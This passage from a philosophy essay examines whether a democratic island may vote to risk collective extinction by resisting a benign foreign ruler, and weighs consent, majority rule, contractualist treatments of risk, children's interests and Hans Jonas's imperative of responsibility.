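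Rawls's ideal society is less idealised than the island. Its citizens act justly, but they still have limited memories and worry about their own affairs, so Porter and Gibbons expect them to be only slightly less ignorant and short-sighted than real voters. Their argument therefore shows why a conclusion about the islanders may not apply to any democracy that people could build, but it doesn't show that the islanders would vote badly.

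### The case for keeping the decision democratic

Špecián thinks democracy can still cope with dangers that humans create. In a complex society, useful knowledge is spread across many people, and a small group of rulers can learn only a fraction of it. Existing democracies are also more peaceful and prosperous than autocracies and protect basic rights better. He says critics of democracy struggle to name an attractive alternative that exists.

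He admits that crowds are wise only if people sincerely try to get the answer right and their mistakes are random. He wants people to try out new democratic procedures online, where "failures must be survivable". Robert Dahl, an American political scientist whom Hannon quotes in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, called democracy a gamble that a people acting for itself "will learn how to act rightly", but the islanders won't learn anything if they lose. Porter and Gibbons's experiments face a similar problem, because a country might halve its risk of extinction and notice no difference for a century. The experiments could therefore test only how well a system handles smaller dangers.

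Cremer and Kemp want more democracy in decisions about catastrophic risk, with ordinary citizens deliberating and being asked to approve risky policies. They give three reasons. Humanity's future belongs to everyone, so excluding people from decisions about it needs a compelling justification. Groups whose members think differently solve problems better than more uniform groups of able people. Voters can also limit risk-taking, because they are unlikely to accept a disaster that might kill them. They cite surveys that find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and complaints from others that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

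The second reason rests partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Both the theorem and its use in defence of democracy are disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The third reason fails in the island case because voters restrain only the risks they don't want to take.

Cremer and Kemp offer a better argument against handing the decision to a panel of experts. They argue that people cannot identify threats to humanity's future without deciding which futures are worth having. Porter and Gibbons count some permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, even if nobody dies. Suppose that all of humanity received the outside power's offer, and a panel had to minimise existential risk. The panel would first have to decide whether permanent rule by a kind master was one of those catastrophes. Accepting the offer would make catastrophe certain if it was, and would be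 the safe choice if it was not. The experts would therefore be deciding how bad subjection is, and they have no special knowledge of that.

This also limits what Porter and Gibbons's argument can show about deliberate choices. If voters do nothing about an asteroid because they never think about it, an institution that reduces the risk gives them something they would want. The islanders, however, have thought about the danger and accept it for the sake of something else. We need to show that the risk isn't worth taking before we call their democracy defective for taking it.

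Other defenders of democracy value it apart from its results. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that giving each person an equal say is valuable in itself because it publicly treats people as equals. Porter and Gibbons can reply that the dead have no say at all. But a smaller risk of death has to be weighed against the loss of equality, and Christiano gives a reason to count that loss even if the experts govern well. He also thinks the principle behind democracy limits its authority, so he need not accept everything a majority decides.

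### Would an ideal vote bind or excuse a real people?

No real electorate votes under the islanders' conditions. A government might still argue that its citizens would choose to resist if they were fully informed and had deliberated, and that it may therefore resist on their behalf.

Ronald Dworkin objected to a similar use of Rawls's theory in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a surgeon lies to a patient about the dangers of an operation, and she would have agreed to it even if he had told her the truth. He has still wronged her. Actual consent can give others permission to do what would otherwise wrong us, but the fact that we would have consented does not have the same effect. (Whether a government may presume the consent of people it endangers when it can't ask them is a harder question.)

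A hypothetical vote can still be evidence about what people have reason to do. If well-informed islanders would reject the offer, real islanders should find out why. But if the real islanders vote to accept it out of fear, and an official is sure that calmer voters would have resisted, she has a reason to ask for a second vote but no right to start the war. If they instead vote to resist after a dishonest campaign, the agreement of ideal voters may show that they chose well, but it doesn't make their consent informed.

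The ideal choice may also be a bad one for real people. Resistance might have a 70 percent chance of success, but only if everyone stays calm and follows the plan. Ideal voters could rely on one another to do that, but real islanders might panic, and their chance might be 40 percent. The useful question is what ideal voters would advise the real islanders to do, given the islanders' faults, rather than what ideal voters would do themselves.

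Suppose a professor says she has worked out how the ideal vote would go, after studying the islanders for years and simulating their debates on a computer. She may know much more about the missile than they do, but to predict the vote she must also predict how each of them would weigh freedom against life after hearing every argument. People's values can change during such a debate, and the result may depend on who speaks first. She could easily mistake her own values for the ones they would reach.

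David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, accepts that some people judge political questions better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects rule by such people because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those they ruled could reasonably object. The professor can instead simply show the islanders her evidence and let them vote. If she is right, they may reach the result she predicted. If an emergency left no time for a vote, her prediction might be the best guide available, but it would not be the islanders' consent.

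Like Lovett and Zuehl's flawless algorithm, a professor who went to war on the islanders' behalf without asking them would have taken the decision away from them, even if the professor's prediction was perfect.

Hypothetical agreement can even support taking people's votes away. Porter and Gibbons note that people in Rawls's original position might unanimously agree to a system that gives citizens unequal political power. Such a system would have everyone's hypothetical consent, though the citizens living under it might never have had a vote on it.

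### What remains after every improvement

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that laws are legitimate only if all citizens could assent to them in a properly conducted discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people will probably still disagree deeply after the discussion. Some theorists reply that a weaker consensus is enough, in which people accept the same reasons but weigh them differently. That may be enough for a tax law, but it would not settle the island's decision, which depends entirely on how people weigh freedom against survival, even if everyone agrees that both matter.

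Suppose the vote is no longer unanimous. After a year of open debate, all 751 adults accept the 30 percent figure, but 400 think life under foreign rule would be worth less than 70 to them and 351 think it would be worth more. The majority therefore votes for resistance. Nobody has misunderstood anything, and further debate may not change any votes.

The 351 would then face a risk of death that they had refused. In a real election, the winners might say that the losers had been misinformed or had not thought about the question, but they can't say that here. Better voting conditions make the losers' refusal harder to dismiss.

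The 249 children have neither agreed nor refused. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a mathematical study of collective consent, assumes that legitimacy depends on respecting "the input of those it affects". The islanders could lower the voting age, and some of the older children might vote as sensibly as their parents, but the babies still could not vote, however fair the procedure was.

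## May a majority accept a deadly risk for those who refuse it?

Suppose the islanders vote again, and this time 601 adults choose resistance and 150 choose foreign rule. They all accept the 30 percent figure. On the scale where freedom is worth 100 and death zero, each of the 601 thinks life under the garrison would be worth 50 to her, so she prefers resistance, a gamble worth 70. Each of the 150 thinks it would be worth 85, so by her own values the gamble is worse than foreign rule.

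When the vote was unanimous, every adult had authorised the risk to herself. The 601 need some other justification for exposing the 150.

### Why losing a vote is not consenting

Consent is personal, so if four patients on a ward vote that the fifth should have an operation, the surgeon still needs the fifth patient's agreement. The 150 islanders voted against the risk, so they have not consented to it.

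People who refuse the risk can hardly consent to the result by voting, because they have no way to withhold consent by staying at home. The majority would expose them to the same risk either way.

Others argue that the 150 consent by living on the island. Rousseau held that once a state exists, residence implies consent. He added in a footnote that this applies only to a free state, because people elsewhere may stay for other reasons, such as having nowhere to flee. The island is a free state, but its people also have nowhere to flee, so his reason for the exception applies to them too.

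Rousseau also thought a citizen consents even to laws she votes against. In his view, voters are judging what the general will is, and the losers learn they were mistaken about it. But a vote can't show the 150 that they were wrong about how much their own lives are worth to them.

A government might still claim that people would have agreed to a risk if it had been able to ask them. German judges considered such a claim in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), which concerned a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The judges rejected several arguments for killing the innocent passengers and crew:

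- People who board an aircraft accept that the state may shoot it down in such an emergency. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are doomed anyway. The judges answered that a life has the same protection however short it will be, and that officials on the ground could seldom be sure what was happening on board.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. The judges thought this treated people as things.
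- The state must protect the people on the ground. The judges agreed, but held that it may use only constitutional means.

The judges concluded that the state would treat the passengers as mere objects if it killed them to save others. They held that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers would not violate human dignity in this way, but they struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

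If anyone says that the 150 accepted the risk by living on the island, they can cite this ruling in reply. They have also explicitly refused, whereas nobody had asked the passengers. But the German state would have killed the passengers itself to save others. On the island, the enemy would do the killing, and the majority would gain nothing from the deaths of the 150. The judges also left open whether citizens may have to give their lives when an attack aims to destroy the community and its legal order, and the outside power's demand comes close to such an attack.

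### Locke and Rousseau on power over life

John Locke, writing in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), thought that no legislature could have unlimited power over its subjects' lives. He reasoned as follows:

1. Nobody can give another person more power than she has herself.
2. Nobody has an arbitrary power to destroy her own life, because people belong to God, who made them.
3. A legislature has only the power that the members of society have given it.
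4. So it can never have a right to "destroy, enslave, or designedly to impoverish the subjects".

Anyone who thinks that a person may choose death over a degraded life will reject the second premise. But the 150 don't need it for their argument. Even if each islander has full power over her own life, she has none over her neighbour's, so the 601 together have authority only over their own lives.

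Locke is an awkward ally for the 150, though. He also denied that a society could hand itself over to the arbitrary rule of another, so he would not have let the islanders accept the offer. And he allowed commanders to send soldiers to almost certain death. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, Locke says, but may not order him to hand over a penny of his own money. The sergeant's power is limited to its purpose, which is to preserve the rest of the community. Resistance on the island would preserve the community's freedom, but it would put everyone's life at risk, and nobody would die under foreign rule. (Locke suspected that anyone who wanted absolute power over him would eventually take his life as well. If the islanders could suspect the same of the garrison, he would have a much better argument for fighting.)

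In the chapter of *The Social Contract* on the right of life and death, Rousseau says the citizen is "no longer the judge" of the dangers the law exposes him to. Rousseau argues that if the government tells a citizen the state needs him to die, he ought to die, because his life is now partly a conditional gift from the state.

This makes some sense, because an army could not hold a line if each soldier decided separately when the danger had become too great. But a surgeon who saves your life does not acquire a right to risk it later, and it is hard to see why a state should. The 150 may owe something to neighbours who have protected them, but resistance would not repay those neighbours by making them safer.

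### Conscription

Democracies compel people to risk death. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and roughly one in eight of the British men who served in the First World War died. In the winter of 1939–40 Finland, a democracy of fewer than four million people, resisted the Soviet Union with a conscript army. About 25,000 Finns died, and the country kept its independence. Some of the conscripts must have thought the war was a mistake. If Finland was still entitled to send them to fight, a majority is sometimes entitled to risk people's lives without their consent.

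The usual defence of conscription is that an army protects everybody, so a man who refuses to serve takes advantage of those who do. This is convincing when the enemy means to kill people, but less so when a conscript would be safe under enemy rule and doesn't much mind who governs him. Finns had good reason to fear for their lives as well as their freedom under Soviet rule. The islanders have no reason to fear for their lives, because the garrison will kill nobody.

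Conscription also spreads danger differently, because conscripts face it so that others can be safer. If a country calls up a tenth of its people and one in eight conscripts dies, it loses a little over 1 percent of its population. On the island everyone faces the same 30 percent risk, including the old, the sick and the children, whom no army would call up.

Many countries excuse conscientious objectors from military service, as Britain did when it introduced conscription in 1916. But the exemption is for people who refuse to kill, so it would not help most of the 150, who object to being killed in a cause they don't share.

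Some people think conscription is always wrong, and they can object to the islanders' plan for the same reason. People who accept conscription but object to the plan have to argue that the island's risk is too great or its cause too weak, not just that the 150 never agreed.

### Judging a risk by people's prospects or by their losses

If consent isn't always necessary, there may be another way to justify a risk to the people who bear it. Thomas Scanlon, who signed the 1996 brief on assisted suicide, developed a theory called contractualism. Under this theory, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People may object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him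 is wrong because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs. The theory should appeal to the 150, because it gives no weight to their being outnumbered four to one.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. The philosopher Johann Frick takes the *ex ante* view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, independent of the other children's outcomes, so about 1,000 will probably die.

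On the rival *ex post* view, we should look at the losses people will eventually suffer. Some child will almost certainly die if we use the second vaccine, and that child's objection is stronger than any objection to a paralysed leg. We should therefore choose the first.

Frick disagrees, and considers a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death zero, the first vaccine gives her 8 and the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we made the best choice for her at the time.

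Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it has unacceptable results. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weak. You can let him shoot at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will disfigure their occupants and reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should now let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the glass is opaque, and thinks contractualists should improve the *ex post* view instead.

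Even if Frick is right about the vaccines, his argument does not justify to the 150 the choice to resist. It works only when a policy improves everyone's prospects. Resistance gives each of the 150 a prospect worth 70 by their own values, instead of a life worth 85, so nobody can tell them that resistance was best for them.

A follower of Frick could then compare individual objections, assuming that one person's numbers can be compared with another's. Each of the 150 loses 15 if the island resists, and each of the 601 loses 20 if it submits, so the strongest objection is to submission. But if the 150 valued life under the garrison at 95, each of them would lose 25 if the island resisted, and the strongest objection would be to resistance.

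This comparison gives great power to people with extreme views. Nobody who thinks freedom at least as good as foreign rule can lose more than 30 through resistance. But an islander who thought life under the garrison worthless would lose 70 through submission. Hers would be the strongest objection on the island, so she alone would be enough to commit everyone to the gamble. Scanlon could reply that contractualists consider what people in a given position normally have reason to want, not what each actual person wants. Someone would then have to decide how much self-government is normally worth, which is what the islanders disagree about.

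### Vaccines, roads and a risk that kills everyone

No moral theory can forbid every risk to people who haven't agreed to it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are ways of adding up harms and benefits under another name. She thinks the rest work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct.

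Endörfer discusses air travel. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be hurt. On the *ex ante* view, flying is permissible because each person's risk is so small. On the *ex post* view, it seems wrong because somebody will almost certainly be severely injured so that other people can travel.

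Endörfer thinks the *ex post* view is less restrictive than this if the victims receive compensation. He also thinks that compensation is hard to justify on Frick's view. If a farmer's loss of an arm calls for a million euros, discounting the complaint by the tiny risk of that loss seems to reduce the compensation to one euro, which would be a callous offer.

Vaccination and road traffic are easier to justify than Endörfer's flights, because most people exposed to the danger also benefit. Each person's risk is small, and safety rules can make it smaller. People who are hurt, or their families, can receive compensation, and if too many people die, the survivors can change the rules. Resistance on the island has none of these advantages for the 150. The risk is enormous, they do not want the benefit, and if resistance fails, nobody will be left to pay compensation or learn from the mistake.

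The islanders' risks are also perfectly correlated: either all of them will live or all will die. Oddly, this makes the gamble look better on the *ex post* view. Suppose resistance were certain to kill 300 islanders picked at random. Each person would still run a 30 percent risk, but some deaths would be certain and would count in full. In the actual case there is a 70 percent chance that nobody dies, so a defender of the *ex post* view may discount the deaths, as Endörfer allows when no injury is foreseeable. Losing 300 people for certain would then be worse than a 30 percent risk of losing everyone.

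Many people would think the opposite, because at least 700 islanders would survive the first plan. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) argues on related grounds, against the most popular versions of both views, that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that many people will suffer serious harm. A contractualist might also answer that it is worse for each islander if nobody she loves outlives her, so each has a stronger objection on her own behalf even though her chance of dying is the same.

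*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which we discount a person's objection by the objective risk and not by our uncertainty. If the enemy has already built a working missile, the islanders will certainly die if they resist, and the 30 percent figure measures only their ignorance. Each of the 150 would then have an objection at full strength, but nobody could find that out before the vote.

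### Choosing for people who take fewer risks

Some of the 150 may value life under the garrison no more than the majority do and still refuse the gamble. A woman who values that life at 60 may turn down a gamble with an expected value of 70 because she gives more weight to the worst outcome.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this can be rational. In her theory, a person may weight each possible gain by a "risk function" of its probability instead of by the probability itself. The function represents how much the person cares about gains that only some outcomes would bring. If it squares the probability, a 70 percent chance of freedom gets a weight of 0.7² = 0.49. Resistance is then worth 49 to the person, less than the 60 that life under foreign rule is worth.

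In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) asks how we should choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but help a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks you should give him ice, even if you would risk heat on your own shoulder.

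Her rule is that when we take a risk for someone else, we should follow his own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume he is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Knowing that most people like chocolate helps when you buy ice cream for a stranger, but it isn't enough to know that most people would take a risk when you are taking it for him and a sizeable minority would refuse.

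In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) reports Buchak's rough estimate that a person can reasonably care at most about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. At that limit, a 50 percent chance of a good outcome gets a weight of one-sixth. If we extend this to other probabilities with a curve like the squaring function but steeper, a 70 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.4. Someone choosing for an unknown islander should then resist only if foreign rule would be worth less than about 40 to her.

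But the islanders have voted, so their preferences are known. Buchak's rule favours accepting the offer for the sake of the 150 and resisting for the sake of the 601, and the island can't do both. As Mogensen notes, the rule covers decisions for one individual and doesn't cover groups whose members would be affected differently.

*Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) agrees that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that other contractualists set for acceptable risk, and suggests starting from a population's average risk preference. But on the island, the average would mostly reflect the majority's preference, and the more cautious islanders could reject it for the same reason.

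Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, defends following people's preferences when they all agree, are rational, have the same evidence and know what would be good for them. He thinks that choosing a policy none of them wanted would fail to respect their autonomy. That is a strong reason to respect the adults' original, unanimous vote as far as their own lives were concerned. The principle no longer applies once 150 people refuse.

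### Christiano's limits on democratic authority

Another approach starts from the majority's right to decide. Christiano holds that giving citizens an equal say publicly treats them as equals, so they must usually obey a democratic decision even when it is unjust. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) sets out and criticises the limits Christiano places on this authority.

According to Christiano, the principle of public equality supports the right to vote, core liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum standard of living. If an assembly passes a law that takes the vote away from some sane adults or suspends their core rights, it rejects the equality on which its authority depends, and citizens have no democratic duty to obey that law. The assembly also may not sacrifice one person's basic rights to satisfy many people's lesser interests.

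These limits seem to help the 601 more than the 150. Resisting exposes everyone to the same danger but leaves them all with a vote, while accepting the offer would permanently deprive them all of a say in their own laws.

Another of Christiano's limits might help the 150 more. It concerns persistent minorities, such as indigenous peoples in some countries, who lose almost every vote even though nobody has taken away their rights. Most people who lose a vote can hope to win the next one, but persistent minorities can't, so Christiano adds that a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some minimum. The 150 may have won plenty of votes before, but if resistance fails there won't be another vote. Ten asks why the minimum should protect only persistent minorities when decisions may harm other groups more severely. If it protects everyone, the 150 can argue that nobody has authority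 to expose them to death, though the 601 can reply that lifelong subjection is also below any acceptable minimum.

Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, is not convinced that we respect people by obeying their votes. He points out that when a decision binds everyone, each citizen gains a little control over other people's lives and loses a lot of control over her own. An islander who votes against resistance has one vote in 751 on whether she and her neighbours will live or die, so she has almost no control over her own survival.

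Viehoff still thinks democratic decisions can have authority, but for a different reason. When people have to act together but disagree, a vote prevents the strongest from getting their way by force. Without a vote, whoever controlled the armoury would probably decide the island's fate. But he denies that a vote has this authority if the expected injustice is too great, or if the majority thinks only of its own advantage. On his account, the 150 might have a duty not to sabotage the island's defences, but only if the 601 had taken the lives of the 150 as seriously as their own.

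### A veto also imposes an outcome

Giving the 150 a veto would protect them, but they would then impose lifelong domination on 601 people who were willing to risk their lives to avoid it.

A veto usually leaves things as they are, as when one flat owner blocks a new lift and the residents go on using the stairs. But the islanders can't keep their present life, because the outside power will either rule them or fight them. A single adult could put the other 750 under a garrison for life if resistance needs unanimous support, or expose them to a 30 percent risk of death if submission does. The islanders therefore have to choose what happens if they disagree before they can use a unanimity rule, and that choice will probably decide the outcome.

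The outside power would do the killing if the island resisted, just as it would subject the 601 if the island surrendered. If a defender of the veto says that the 150 merely declined to help and are not responsible for what the enemy does after a surrender, the majority can say the same about what the enemy does if the island resists.

A more persuasive argument is that a claim not to be exposed to death is stronger than a claim to self-government. If the majority's plan were certain to kill the 150, this would probably settle the matter. But the islanders are comparing a risk of death with the certainty of subjection, and they weigh these differently. Anyone who rules for the 150 because survival matters more, or for the 601 because freedom matters more, is applying their own values to everybody.

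Suppose two prisoners serving life sentences are handcuffed together. One wants to run, although there is a 30 percent chance that the guards will shoot them both. The other would rather stay. It seems wrong for the first to drag the second over the wall, even though he will otherwise spend his life in prison. Being allowed to risk his own life doesn't entitle him to use another man's body to escape.

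The 601 would not have to drag anyone, because they could resist without the others' help. They are more like a prisoner in a separate cell whose guards have said they may shoot both him and his neighbour if he runs. It is much less clear that he has to stay. If he had to, any tyrant could keep people in subjection forever by threatening someone who had not agreed to their escape. But he can't ignore his neighbour either. Before running, he would need a serious chance of success, and he would need to have looked for a way out that didn't endanger the other man.

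This symmetry is a strong objection to giving each islander a veto, but weaker support for majority rule. Both options impose something on people who refuse it, but that does not make them equally bad. People who have submitted can still hope for change, unlike the dead. If death seems worse because nobody can recover from it, the 601 should need better reasons as the risk rises, even if they never need everybody's agreement.

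### Larger majorities, compensation and exit

The islanders could require more than a bare majority. Rousseau thought that the original social contract needed unanimous consent, and that later votes should come closer to unanimity the more serious the question was. When a decision was urgent, however, a majority of one could be enough. The decision to resist may be both grave and urgent. (The mathematician Olle Häggström has applied a majority standard to the risks of AI.)

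The 601 make up just over 80 percent of the voters, so they would win under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. Under a 90 percent rule they would need 676 votes, and the 150 would impose submission on them. A high threshold is a reasonable precaution if wrongly choosing death is worse than wrongly choosing subjection. It also reduces the number of people who can be exposed to the risk against their will. A 95 percent rule would leave at most 37, but each would have as much reason to complain as each of the 150 has now.

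Compensation can help only in some cases. The majority could promise the 150 land or money if the island survives. A dissenter has a 70 percent chance of collecting, so her life in freedom would have to be worth 85 / 0.7, or about 121, to make the gamble as good for her as foreign rule. Compensation would have to add about 21 points to a life already worth 100. A dissenter who freely took such a deal would have consented, and one who had it imposed on her would at least have less to complain about.

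If everyone's consent were necessary, people could withhold it to get better terms, a danger Viehoff warns of in democratic procedures generally. For example, an islander who secretly wanted to resist might vote against resistance until her neighbours gave her the harbour.

Letting the dissenters leave would be better than any of these remedies. If a neutral ship could take the 150 to a safe country, they would avoid the risk and the 601 could still fight for their freedom. The dissenters would lose their homes, so the majority should pay for the voyage and help them settle. A right to leave would not be enough unless they also had time to go and a country willing to take them. If there were an empty island nearby, the 601 could move there instead, provided the outside power left them alone.

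An adult who had a place on the ship and chose to stay would come much closer to accepting the risk than one who only lost a vote. If the majority could have arranged such a ship but went to war without trying, the 150 would have a serious complaint, even if no vote could have let them block the war.

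## Children, future people and outsiders

Suppose the 150 dissenters change their minds, so that all 751 adults again favour resistance. Each adult has now authorised the risk to herself. But if resistance fails, 249 children who had no vote will die too. The adults could reply that parents often accept dangers on their children's behalf, and that every parent on the island has agreed to this one.

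### What parents may accept for a child

Parents may sometimes accept a very large risk for their child. If a baby will die within weeks without a heart operation, the parents may consent even if the operation kills three babies in ten. So to judge whether the islanders may accept their risk on behalf of their children, we need to know what the children would gain as well as how large the risk is.

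An adult may risk her own life for reasons nobody else shares. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it, but courts regularly order the same transfusion for her baby. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had taken her nine-year-old niece out in the evening to offer religious magazines in the street. The Court said that parents' freedom to become martyrs does not extend to making martyrs of their young children.

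The Philosophers' Brief defended a patient's right to choose death according to her own convictions about what gives life value. A baby has no such convictions, and her mother's are not a substitute. Parents may authorise risks to their child, but only for the child's sake.

Courts usually ask what is in the child's best interests. On the scale where freedom is worth 100 and death zero, resistance meets this standard only if life under the garrison would be worth less than 70 to the child. That is harder to show for a baby than for her mother. The mother has helped to make the island's laws and is proud of it, so she may value her own life under foreign rule at 50. The baby would grow up with food, a school and friends, and would remember nothing else. If her life would be worth 80, resistance would leave her 10 points worse off on average. A republican can argue that having a master is bad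 for her whether or not she minds, but he still has to show that it would take away at least 30 percent of what makes her life good.

Parents don't always have to do what is best for their child. They may take a child skiing, for example, despite the risk. The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema has proposed that the state should overrule parents only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. This standard gives parents more freedom in ordinary cases, but a 30 percent risk of death is plainly significant. The islanders would have to show that submission would harm their children about as badly.

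Another standard comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future. She can't use some rights until she grows up, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate them now by closing off her options. Death would close off all of them, while foreign rule would leave most of them open but permanently take away her chance to help make the island's laws.

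Kwan (2025) argues in *Ecological Sustainability* that a people can't permanently waive its right to self-determination while it continues to exist, because future members would have no say in the decision. If he is right, adults can surrender, but they can't give up their children's claim to govern themselves.

The open-future standard therefore counts against both options, but more strongly against the one that risks children's lives. A girl who grows up under the garrison keeps her claim to an open future, and in twenty years she and her friends can decide for themselves whether freedom is worth dying for, which she could not do if she died as a baby. They may never get another 70 percent chance of success, and that is a real loss.

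The ancient historian Josephus reports that when Roman troops were about to capture the fortress of Masada, in AD 73 or 74, the Jewish rebels inside killed their wives and children and then one another to escape slavery. Historians dispute how much of this happened. Many people who admire the men's refusal to surrender are appalled by what they did to the children. In September 1979, two East German families with four children between them flew over the border at night in a balloon they had sewn themselves. Although the parents risked their children's lives for freedom, most people think well of them.

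The families in the balloon were not trying to kill anyone, and they hoped that all eight of them would land safely. The islanders can say the same. But we would probably think less well of the flight if the parents had believed that the balloon had a three in ten chance of crashing. The case suggests that parents may accept some risk to their children for the sake of freedom, but it does not suggest that they may expose their children to every risk they would accept for themselves.

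Some of the 249 are teenagers, who can have serious views about foreign rule. Since 1985, English law has allowed a child under 16 to consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough, although judges have overruled competent teenagers who refused life-saving treatment. The islanders should ask their older children, and a sixteen-year-old's agreement would count for something, but it would not amount to consent from the babies.

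If the outside power meant to enslave the children or let them starve, their parents could accept a grave risk to save them. But under the actual offer the children would live comfortably, so a 30 percent risk of death looks far too high, and third parties might be entitled to step in. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) describes how Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman compare states to parents. In their view, outsiders may interfere with parents who fail to treat their children as morality requires, and likewise with states that fail to protect their citizens' basic rights. On the island the two cases are nearly the same, because the voters who make up the state include the children's parents.

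### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

Suppose the outside power makes its offer to all of humanity, and every adult on Earth votes to resist. If resistance fails, the human species will end. Jaspers thought it permissible to risk all life for the sake of a life worth living. Hans Jonas (1903–1993) disagreed.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas allowed that an individual's right to suicide is debatable, but he held that humanity has no such right and may not gamble with its survival. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his rule that the existence or essence of "man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action".

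This rule does not forbid the original island vote, because humanity would survive the islanders' deaths. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) sees a great difference between losing one community and losing humanity. He recalls the old saying "Let justice be done, and may the world perish", which people could sensibly say when the "world" they meant was a city or a kingdom that others would replace, but not when the whole human world might perish.

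Jonas thought that existing moral theories could not explain what would be wrong with that. Kant tells each person to act only on principles that she could, without contradiction, will everybody to follow. But one can think without contradiction that humanity might end, or that people might sacrifice the existence of later generations for their own happiness. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, one version of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He meant it to guide government policy more than private conduct, and he admitted that its ultimate basis could only be metaphysical.

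Toya (2021), in *The Foundation of the Imperative of Responsibility in Hans Jonas*, reconstructs that basis. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing can be good or bad unless something exists. The possibility of value is itself valuable, so it is better for there to be something than nothing.
2. Every living thing works to stay alive, and in that sense prefers existing to not existing. Purpose and value are therefore part of nature and not just human inventions.
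3. When a vulnerable living thing is in the power of someone who can respond to its need, she is responsible for it. A newborn baby is the clearest example. "Look and you know," Jonas wrote.
4. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility.
5. Responsibility can exist in the world only as long as they do, so their first responsibility is to make sure that there will be human beings in the future.

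Jonas says that we owe this to "the idea of Man", not to future individuals, who don't yet exist and so have no rights. This avoids the puzzle of how people who may never exist can have claims on us. It also means that later generations can't release us from the duty by being content. Jonas thought that if our descendants did not protest at having lost their dignity, their silence would be "the gravest accusation" against us, since we might have shaped what they wanted. An islander who fears that her grandchildren will be happy under the garrison could use this argument.

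Critics mostly object to the second step. Biologists can explain how a plant turns towards the light without supposing that nature contains purposes or values. Jonas replied that a nature without value is also a metaphysical theory, which science assumes but does not prove. Toya answers that even if this is true, nothing compels us to adopt Jonas's theory instead. Its main support is what people feel when they look at a newborn baby, and some people may not feel it. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, finds Jonas's direct appeal to nature "rather naive, indeed troubling". Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, discuss a narrower doubt held by the French philosopher Paul Ricœur. Biology may show that life tries to continue, but Jonas wants a recognisably human life to continue, and biology does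 not show why that matters.

Someone can accept that nature has purposes and still reject Jonas's conclusion. A fox tries to keep itself and its cubs alive, not to preserve its species. The last step of the argument is also doubtful, because doctors have duties to their patients, but it doesn't follow that there must always be doctors. A world without illness would lose nothing by having no doctors. Jonas has to show that responsibility is valuable in itself and not just because vulnerable creatures need it. He accepted a hard consequence of his view, that the human story ought to go on even if it always contained more unhappiness than happiness.

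Jonas's rule is also unclear because it protects humanity's essence as well as its existence. Resistance would risk humanity's existence, but submission might risk its essence if people under a permanent master could no longer live truly human lives. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux explain that Jonas recognised both duties but put existence first, since people who don't exist can't live well or badly. He thought the priority in an emergency was to "keep open the horizon of possibilities". He would therefore probably have told humanity to accept the offer, provided that people could still take responsibility for one another under foreign rule. His answer might change if the master meant to control them with drugs or electrodes, because he feared that such methods would turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems".

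### Is the loss of future people a reason?

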